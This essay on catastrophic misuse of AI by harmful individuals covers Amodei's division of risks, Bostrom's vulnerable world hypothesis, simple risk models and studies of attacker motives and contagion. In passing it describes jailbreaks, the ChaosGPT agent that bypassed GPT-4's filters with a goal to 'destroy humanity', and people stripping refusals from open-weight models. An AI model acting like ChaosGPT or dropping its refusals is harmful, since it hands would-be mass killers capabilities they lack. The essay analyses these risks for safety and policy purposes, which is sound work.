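# AI misuse by harmful people among the wider population

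## What is the concern, and how does it differ from risk from AI developers?

Harmful actors among the general public could use advanced AI systems to cause serious harm, including mass death. These actors are individuals or small private groups who intend serious harm to others, whatever their motive. The danger exists even if every AI developer is careful and well-intentioned, because developers offer their systems to so many people that a few will want to do something terrible. Most people with such aims have so far lacked the skill to carry them out. An AI system that supplied that skill to anyone who asked would remove this obstacle, and a single successful attack with a weapon such as a contagious pathogen could kill millions.

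### Models, safeguards and uplift

Most of the discussion concerns large language models and the agents built from them, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model only through a service it controls. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. A frontier model, whether closed or open-weight, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

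Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, ban abusers, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. On a closed model, a developer can tighten these safeguards the day after it discovers a problem. Publishing a model's weights is much harder to reverse. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "many post-deployment safety levers disappear once weights are public". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, also reports this difficulty. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace.

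How much this misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do by other means. A chatbot gives no uplift by repeating a fact that a search engine returns in seconds, but it might give a lot if it keeps helping someone with a difficult procedure after five failed attempts.

Harms from AI can also be separated by whose aims lie behind them. Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) gives the usual definitions. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but an error caused it. More precisely, misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. Developer risk is broader and covers danger from the goals, negligence or power of those who build and control AI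 systems. It includes a company that tests its systems carelessly as well as one that wants to rule.

### History of the idea

This concern predates current AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) contrasted the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies of the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication added to the danger, because an engineered organism can make more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also discussed Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people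 in a 17-year bombing campaign, and remarked how lucky it was that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Joy's argument depends on dangerous knowledge becoming common. Later writers proposed that this could happen through a machine that does the expert's part of the work. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) developed this idea for machine learning in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a workshop at Oxford the year before. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and distinguished it from the subject of AI safety research, which at the time was unintended harm.

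Brundage and colleagues' main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Doing this well takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, people who could never afford that labour can attempt the attack, and those who could afford it can attempt it far more often and against victims who were previously not worth the effort. They also expected AI to make some people more willing to attack, since someone who feels safe from discovery and never has to see the victim may do things he would otherwise have avoided. This claim is more speculative than the one about cost, but it is important because it means AI could affect people's motives as well as their abilities. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so their scenarios are modest, such as a wave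 of ransomware or a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a minister.

By 2023, the concern had grown in scale. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) counted malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude, and the risk of an engineered pandemic with it. The claim about pandemic risk assumes that the newly capable people would be about as dangerous, on average, as the 30,000 are now. There are reasons to doubt this assumption, and Dario Amodei, a contributor to the 2018 report, has since given one that implies a greater risk.

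### Amodei's division

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 26 January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI (Kahn, 2026). In it, he asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that a national security adviser has to decide what to fear from this "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

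People might fear powerful AI because of its own intentions, which is the problem of misalignment, or because of the economic and social upheaval it would bring. Amodei distinguishes two other dangers, which would remain even if AI did as it was told. The first is misuse for destruction, in which terrorists or other rogue actors could use AI to destroy on a scale that was previously out of their reach. The second is misuse for seizing power, in which a dictator, state or company that controls powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else. Buck Shlegeris draws much the same line in *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, between weak actors who gain dangerous capabilities and powerful ones who already control the AI systems, and argues that the two problems need different remedies.

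Amodei argues that a massacre requires both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of strangers usually has none of these. AI would break this correlation because, he writes, "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If that is right, the people AI newly enables would be more dangerous per head than today's experts, and a calculation that treats them as additional experts would underestimate the risk. The correlation is Amodei's judgement about the kind of person who becomes a virologist. He acknowledges that many known terrorists have been fairly well educated, but replies that when an attack demands high ability, only the able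 ones succeed and get noticed.

Amodei argues that small actors are the main worry for destruction and large ones for the seizure of power. To seize power, he reasons, one actor has to become stronger than all the others together, so the actors to watch are those that are already strong or closest to the technology. Destruction requires only a form of attack that is much easier to carry out than to defend against, so strength matters less and the defender has to guard against whichever threats are most numerous. Amodei considers the seizure of power the greater danger, probably by a substantial margin, and includes AI companies among those who might attempt it.

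### Harmful actors and developers compared

| | Harmful actors | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Unknown; anyone with access could be one | A few at the frontier |
| Resources | A rented or downloaded model, and usually little else | Data centres, frontier models, expert staff, millions of users |
| Typical motive | Grievance, malice or ideology | Profit, rivalry, sometimes power |
| Deterrence and oversight | Weak, above all against people ready to die | Possible, if governments use the means they have |
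| Who can act against them | Developers, police, sellers of dangerous materials, health services | Governments, courts, employees, the public |

Much of the difference between the two risks follows from motive. In most accounts, a developer that causes a catastrophe does so while pursuing something else. The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk) argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Regulators can deter such people with penalties that outweigh the benefit, and Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly propose that AI companies bear legal liability for harms they could have averted. A harmful actor, however, wants the harm itself. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to bring about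 the end of the world, and no fine or prison term outweighs such a goal.

Oversight also differs, because governments know who the large developers are but have no list of harmful actors. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei notes. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years without AI, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks even harder to attribute. Governments can oversee AI companies, but competition between companies and between countries gives them reasons not to, and Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate.

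The last row of the table shows that the developer of a closed model is one of the main defences against harmful actors, since it can refuse a request or close an account while a plot is still being planned. But the same company is what others need protection from when the concern is developer risk. A measure that gives developers more control over who uses AI, and for what, therefore helps with the first danger and may make the second worse. A researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), describes the choice as one between control and distribution, and expects bad results at either extreme.

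### Why obedience does not remove the risk

Good developers and well-behaved models would not be enough to prevent misuse, as a 2022 case recounted by Hendrycks and colleagues shows. Researchers took an AI system built to design new medicines, which searched for therapeutic, non-toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier than any known agent. The system worked as its users intended. To turn a candidate into a weapon, someone would still have to make the chemical and deliver it. Whatever protection there was came from the difficulty of those steps and the users' good intentions, not from the system's reliability.

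A chatbot takes instructions from both its developer and its users. The developer can train the model to put the developer's rules, such as a rule against helping anyone build weapons, above a user's wishes. A harmful user can then lie about their purpose, split the project into innocent-looking questions, or look for a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that gets past the training. Even a model that obeys the rule perfectly has to work out which requests it covers, often with no way to tell who is asking or why.

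Progress on alignment may even make misuse easier, because a model that follows its user's intentions more faithfully is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

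### Borderline cases

Some cases involve both misuse and risk from developers, such as an employee stealing a model's weights. The thief works for the developer, and poor security is the developer's negligence, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues class theft and leaks as organisational risk. If the thief means to build a weapon, or sells the weights to someone who does, the resulting harm is misuse. If the thief publishes the weights because they believe AI should be free, the theft is reckless, and misuse begins only when someone downloads the model intending harm. In either case the developer loses its safeguards, and the model becomes as hard to control as one whose weights the developer released on purpose. Better security would help against both kinds of danger, so it is the least contentious place to spend effort.

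When a group downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals to plan an attack, this is misuse because the group intends the harm. The developer contributed by publishing the model, perhaps with good intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that releases a biological model in the hope of saving lives, and point out that where many teams could make such a release, the least cautious one decides for everyone. Hobbyists who remove a model's refusals and share the result similarly supply harmful people with a tool, without planning to hurt anyone themselves.

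Criminals may also train their own systems, as Brundage and colleagues anticipated when they wrote of criminals who train machines to hack or to deceive victims. Such a criminal is both developer and user. Taken literally, this is developer risk, but in every row of the table above the criminal looks like a harmful actor: one of many, short of resources, hidden, and intent on harm. The usual remedies for developers don't apply either, because a fraudster will not publish a safety policy and falls below the revenue threshold in the American state laws. Few actors can afford to train a cutting-edge system, so a criminal's own model is likely to lag well behind the frontier, though it may still be good enough for a narrow purpose such as fraud.

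State-backed teams are the hardest to classify. A dozen hackers on a government payroll may use the same rented model and the same tricks as a private gang, and Amodei reports that attackers have already used AI-led hacking on a large scale for state-sponsored espionage. A safeguard that detects suspicious requests can work regardless of who employs the user. But a state can fund years of work, shelter its people from arrest, and perhaps obtain another model if a company cuts off access. It also has territory and interests that other states can threaten or bargain over, so deterrence and treaties can have some influence on it. It therefore makes sense to treat a state-backed team as a small harmful actor when designing filters and as a large one when designing policy.

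### Does the line between misuse and misalignment hold?

Richard Ngo, who researched the question at OpenAI, makes a more general objection. His *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. While AI systems are tools, it is clear whose aims they serve. Once they are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself. An agent that a person sent to do harm then behaves much like one that arrived at a harmful aim on its own. They differ only in how they start, and Ngo doubts that this difference should organise the whole subject.

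Hendrycks and colleagues describe an early, harmless example. A month after GPT-4 was released, an open-source project called ChaosGPT bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent collected material on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it achieved nothing because it could not plan over long periods or hack computers. If it had been competent, knowing that a person had given it the goal would have been of little use to someone who encountered it partway through its work.

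Ngo backs the claim with parallels in technical work. Developers use many of the same tools to monitor models for signs of misalignment and users for signs of misuse. A model that behaves well until it switches to misbehaving resembles a model with a deliberately planted hidden trigger, since in both cases some input radically changes the model's behaviour. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, except that the sender of a jailbreak is usually human. On policy, Ngo adds that "misuse" covers actors who require opposite responses. If terrorists are the ones likely to make biological weapons, there is a case against releasing open models. If states are, they will have powerful AI whatever anyone publishes, and open models might help defence more than attack. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately,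 and would classify them by size, regardless of who is in charge.

Grace had raised a related difficulty four years earlier in a post on the AI Impacts site. In its closing example, a man called Bob gets a thriving business from an AI system, whose values then shape the future and leave everyone else worse off. This outcome required both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI, and Grace thinks such combinations are a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

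Much of this is right. As agents do more of the work, the same monitoring will often have to catch both kinds of problem, and nobody should wait to find out whose idea it was before stopping a dangerous agent. But Ngo's replacement still separates small actors from large ones, which is the division that matters most for misuse by harmful people among the wider population, and "grabbing power" poorly describes someone who only wants to kill.

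The first step also matters more than Ngo allows, because prevention happens there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks by which measures work against them, and so treats misuse and misalignment separately. For misuse, it proposes evaluating whether a model can cause serious harm and, if so, securing its weights and restricting its deployment, while for misalignment it starts with good oversight of the model itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise notes that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and may not need the same safeguards as misalignment. The trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, in which a technique reduces one risk while raising the other, also suggests that the two are different problems. A better filter or a closed account might have stopped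 ChaosGPT before the agent acted, but if the wish to destroy humanity had come from the model's training, no check on its customers would have found it.

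## Why might a tiny fraction of harmful people be enough?

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that their rarity may not protect civilisation once mass destruction becomes cheap and simple, because among billions of people someone will have even a very rare motive. His argument covers any technology that gives ordinary people great destructive power. AI could be such a technology, or it could help people use another one.

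### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had required only a piece of metal, two panes of glass to put it between, and a battery to run electricity through it.

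Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret. But he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the secret further. If a government had banned nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why. Some would have guessed correctly, and someone who opposed the ban might have published the answer on principle. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author argued that secrecy itself was harmful.

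Once the secret was out, governments could only try to remove the materials, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who "just want to 'see what would happen'" would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity, while in his pessimistic version law and order collapse.

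Individuals have been unable to build nuclear weapons because fissile material happens to be scarce. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's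 population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Finally, motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, but a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

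A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and easy to use that, in this condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's other types come from the incentives of powerful states, from many small harms that add up, or from accidents, and don't depend on people in this residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment could deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no data for this figure, and it should be tested against the history of real attackers.

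### How easy, and how destructive?

A Type-1 vulnerability can exist even if no single person can destroy the world. Suppose anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at home in an afternoon. A lone attacker would still struggle to build hundreds of them and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But if hundreds of people each destroyed one city, the result would be the same, and they wouldn't need to coordinate.

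When attacks are harder, each one has to do more damage to devastate civilisation. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" case, five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. The great majority of cities would probably survive, although groups such as Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become considerably more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same amount of work produces a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years. Devastating civilisation would therefore take hundreds of successful nuclear projects but only one biological project, which is a large part of why discussion of catastrophic misuse concentrates on pathogens.

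### A simple model

The case in which one success is enough can be written as a formula. Let N be the number of people with access to the technology, q the share of them with harmful aims, a the share of those who try in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

λ = N × q × a × s.

If successful attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in a year is e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Over ten years, it is 1 − e^(−10λ).

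Suppose that a billion people have access, one in a million of them has harmful aims, 1% of those people make an attempt each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. That makes a thousand harmful people, ten attempts a year and one expected success every ten years. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates.

| Case | λ | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
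| Starting values | 0.1 | about 10% | 63% |
| s ten times lower (0.1%) | 0.01 | 1% | about 10% |
| s ten times higher (10%) | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| q halved | 0.05 | 5% | 39% |

If s falls tenfold, perhaps because safeguards improve or materials become harder to buy, a disaster within ten years goes from probable to unlikely. A tenfold rise makes one almost certain. Nobody knows q, a or s to within a factor of ten for the worst kinds of attack, so the formula can't produce a forecast. But it shows that a small q is little reassurance on its own, because a large N can offset it.

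In these terms, Amodei's argument about motive and ability is that s is now very low among the people who would try, and that a capable AI system could raise it.

### Would it help to have fewer harmful people?

In the table, halving q cuts the annual risk roughly in half, but Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%.

Bostrom gives this low figure because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Suppose someone invents a way for an average person to kill at least a million people. Bostrom considers it about equally likely that each user could kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people, enough to devastate civilisation, would then take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers respectively. Civilisation would be devastated in all five cases whether 5,000 people were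 willing to attack or 2,500. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

Bostrom spreads his uncertainty about the number of attackers required evenly over orders of magnitude, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. Halving a number lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the residual contains a thousand people, the fatal cases are those that require between one and a thousand attackers. That range covers three orders of magnitude, so halving the residual removes 0.3/3, or 10%, of the fatal cases. If the residual contains a million people, the range covers six orders of magnitude, and halving the residual removes 5%. Bostrom does not write out this arithmetic, but it gives both of his figures.

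The simple model gives a different answer from Bostrom's because λ is assumed to be known and small, so most years pass without a disaster and each potential attacker who drops out removes a share of the risk. Bostrom in effect assumes that everyone in the residual will act and succeed, so it matters only whether there are enough of them. If λ is very uncertain, the simple model comes close to his result. For example, if λ is equally likely to lie in any of the six tenfold bands between 0.001 and 1,000, the average annual risk is about 54%, and halving q lowers it only to about 49%, a relative cut of 9%. The cut is small because disaster is nearly certain either way in the upper bands, and there was little risk to remove in the lowest. But if every plausible value of λ is below 0.1, halving q does roughly halve the risk.

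The same reasoning applies to other measures, because the risk depends only on the product of the four factors. If Bostrom is right about the range of possibilities, a safeguard that halves the success rate also achieves little. Even a tenfold cut in that rate would lower the average risk in this example only from 54% to about 38%.

Bostrom allows for an exception in the first years of a dangerous technology, when using it may still require specialised equipment and training. If only scientists in one kind of laboratory can use it, screening them could reduce the risk substantially and give others time to prepare defences.

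In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the residual's membership can change. He argues that it can grow because totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise some of its members, and that deradicalisation could shrink it and buy time. He also thinks that even Type-1 attacks probably require some minimum number of people working together. If so, the size of the residual matters more than Bostrom's figures suggest. When an attack takes five people who have to find one another, halving the residual divides the number of possible teams by about 32. An AI system that could do the work of the other four would remove the protection that comes from needing a team.

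### How long would a civilisation last?

John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the calculation to centuries. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, and suggests that advanced biology tends to end them. In his model, E is the number of people or groups who hold a civilisation-ending technology, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

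(1 − P)^(E × y).

When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, as in the simple model but with E × P in place of λ. If E × P is 0.1, the median is about seven years.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million author names, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He acknowledges that far fewer of these people engineer organisms. No known technique would let them end civilisation, but he uses the count to show how many people might be able to exploit such a technique if somebody discovered one.

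If E were 10,000 and P one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the chance of disaster would reach 1% within ten years. If all 180,000 experienced authors held the technology, the median would fall to about 39 years at the same P. Sotos also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely write genetic programs into viruses to treat cancer. If each of them could end civilisation, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1% over ten years, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

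These results depend heavily on P, which Sotos assumes rather than measures. His P covers accidents and incompetence as well as malice, so the survival times are not estimates for deliberate misuse alone. He also assumes the technology never fails once someone triggers it, whereas in the simple model most attempts fail.

The result also depends on how disaster is defined. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Those figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, which would devastate civilisation, by Bostrom's definition, almost at once. Yet the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, presumably because each attack also kills about half of the possible attackers.

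### Are attacks independent?

The simple model and Sotos's model both assume that attackers decide independently. Bostrom expects imitation, arguing that once someone had destroyed a city, everybody would know it could be done and more people would think of doing it. Mass killings in the United States provide some evidence of imitation, though a shooting is far easier to copy than an engineered pandemic.

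Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, studied 176 incidents between 2006 and 2013 in which someone killed four or more people with firearms. They fitted a model in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of another, and found that each one incited at least 0.30 more on average, over about 13 days of raised risk. The new incidents were not especially likely to occur nearby, which fits the idea that national news coverage spreads the impulse. The researchers found no significant contagion in shootings with three or fewer deaths.

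Later estimates of contagion range from none to a great deal. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) estimates that each shooting leads to between 0.46 and 0.90 further shootings, depending on the data set. The model makes no assumption about how quickly the effect fades, but it does assume a constant background rate of shootings, which Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge may be too simple. If shootings became more common for some other reason, the estimates could count part of that rise as contagion.

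According to a University of Alabama summary, Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek compared the timing of mass killings from 2006 to 2013 with 500 simulations of random dates. They found no short-term contagion but left open a longer-term copycat effect. A reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, attributes conflicting findings to differences in method, because grouping events into blocks of time can hide subtle patterns. *Random Acts of Violence?*, a study of 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016, found that the killings appeared to be spread evenly over time and that, within each category, the time since the last one did not help to predict the next. These findings support the simple model's assumption that the killings are independent of one another.

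If each attempt inspires n others on average, and those inspire more in turn, imitation multiplies the total number of attempts by 1/(1 − n). That is a factor of about 1.4 when n is 0.30 and ten when n is 0.90. In the illustrative example, where nearly all attempts fail, an n of 0.30 would raise λ from 0.10 to about 0.14, provided that failures inspire as many imitators as successes do. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in q and s. An n of 0.90 would matter a great deal, especially for weapons such as easy nukes, where devastation takes hundreds of attacks.

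Attacks also prompt defences, so a failed or limited attack could make it harder for imitators to succeed. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, biological laboratories have paid more attention to who has access to their materials, and American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens now have to assess whether the staff who work with them are suitable.

Attackers who never communicate may still depend on the same conditions. If they all use the same AI model, one newly discovered jailbreak raises s for all of them. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to work perfectly, making λ zero, or to fail, making λ 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 43% instead of 63%, because there is a 50% chance that the safeguard prevents them all. The chance of three or more disasters doubles, from 8% to 16%.

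Sotos claims that any spread in P around its average makes survival less likely. This is true when the spread comes from differences between people, such as his extreme case of someone who acquires the technology specifically to use it. But uncertainty about the average itself makes long survival more likely, as the safeguard example shows.

### Do the rates stay constant?

Access to a technology usually spreads, which shortens a civilization's survival. Sotos calculates that a median survival of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of people with access grows by 1% a year. AI could make that number grow much faster, since a new model can reach millions of users within days.

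Defences may improve as well. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as windows that open when someone discovers a dangerous technology and close when an affordable protection arrives. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that dangerous technologies generally have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could counter an engineered disease. If every danger has an antidote, the essay argues, faster progress in many areas is safer because it shortens the wait for protection. In the simple model with a λ of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 18% if a defence takes two years to arrive and 63% if it takes ten.

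Sotos doubts that defences would arrive in time. To stop a new pathogen, people have to detect it, identify it, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease takes hold. They may have to begin again for the next pathogen, since a defence against one attack often does nothing against another. The essay's case for speed therefore depends on having broad defences in place before an attack. An antidote that exists only in a laboratory would not end the period of danger. Faster progress could also bring the dangerous technology sooner without speeding up the institutions that have to deploy the antidote.

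The share of people with harmful aims also varies with what the technology does. Bostrom notes that malicious hackers share some motives with his imagined bombers, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, but that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city's computers. It would be a mistake to take q from ordinary cybercrime and s from the easiest attacks and apply both to a pandemic.

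### Is any technology both easy and catastrophic?

All of these calculations assume that a sufficiently easy and destructive technology can exist. Nielsen calls such technologies "recipes for ruin". He contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that a civilisation like ours is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. He thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk stem from which hypothesis people believe, often without having argued for it. He takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously but is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy of much stronger policing and global governance, which has its own dangers.

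Nielsen's main criticism is that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. It concerns all possible future technologies, and the only direct proof of a recipe for ruin would be to make one. Even that would not show that disaster was nearly inevitable. Physics alone cannot settle the question either, because danger depends on surroundings. A pathogen that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in an immune one, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. A world can therefore become more or less vulnerable without any change in the technology.

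Nielsen disputes the optimistic argument that any simple route to catastrophe would already have occurred in nature. He replies that chance has produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the subject can search where success is likely. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet, drawing oxygen from the carbon dioxide as it burned. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows how a recipe for ruin could seem absurd until shortly before someone discovered it, though it does not show that anything similar is possible on Earth.

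Ćirković considers the urn too crude a picture of how technology develops. Engineers build on existing techniques in steps that other people can follow, so he thinks it should be possible to map where the dangerous inventions lie and avoid them. A good enough map would give warning of a recipe for ruin, but it might also show harmful people where to look.

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated such dangers. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." In biology, some forecasts have overestimated the danger. An article in 2003 said that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and another in 2008 imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. Yet in 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* still listed the idea that amateur biology could equip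 bioterrorists as a myth. That was before AI systems could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

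## How many people want to cause mass harm, and why have so few tried?

Nobody knows how many people would kill on a huge scale if they could. Bostrom guessed that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy civilization, which is more than 8,000 people worldwide. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, argue only that among eight billion people it is "almost certain that at least a handful" will want to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's minimum is about a thousand times higher than theirs.

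Killings that need little skill offer a rough check. Towers and colleagues counted 176 mass killings with firearms in the United States between 2006 and 2013, or 22 a year in a country of about 310 million people. If that rate held for 50 years and each incident had a different killer, about 3.5 people in a million would commit such a killing at some point in their lives. Many of these killers target relatives or other people they know, and presumably very few would want to end civilisation. One in a million therefore looks high for the residual, at least if its members would also be willing to shoot people. The check misses anyone who would release a pathogen from a distance but could not shoot a stranger face to face.

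### What attackers want

Most motives for violence give the attacker a reason to stop somewhere.

| Motive | What the attacker needs | Usual effect on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Victims who can pay, and a chance to spend the proceeds | Limits harm |
| Revenge | The suffering of particular people | Limits harm, unless the attacker blames everyone |
| Coercion | Someone alive and able to give in | Limits harm, though the threat may be enormous |
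| Political ideology | A nation, class or faith that benefits | Protects supporters but can permit massacres of enemies |
| The end of the world | Nothing, or a few chosen survivors | Favours mass killing |
| Notoriety | An audience | Favours a high death toll, but not everyone's death |

Political violence is the best documented of these. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. They worry more about cults and nihilists, who have no such supporters. The FBI now classes some of these people as "nihilistic violent extremists", whose goals come mainly from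 hatred of society and a wish to bring about its collapse.

One practical reason for a racist or nationalist group to avoid biological weapons is that a disease would also kill its own side. Amodei suggests that advances in biology could make it possible to attack people of a particular ancestry, which would remove that reason.

### Torres's typology

In a 2018 typology of people who would want to destroy the world, the philosopher Émile Torres asked who would press a button that instantly killed every human being. Most terrorists would not, but Torres described four kinds of people who might.

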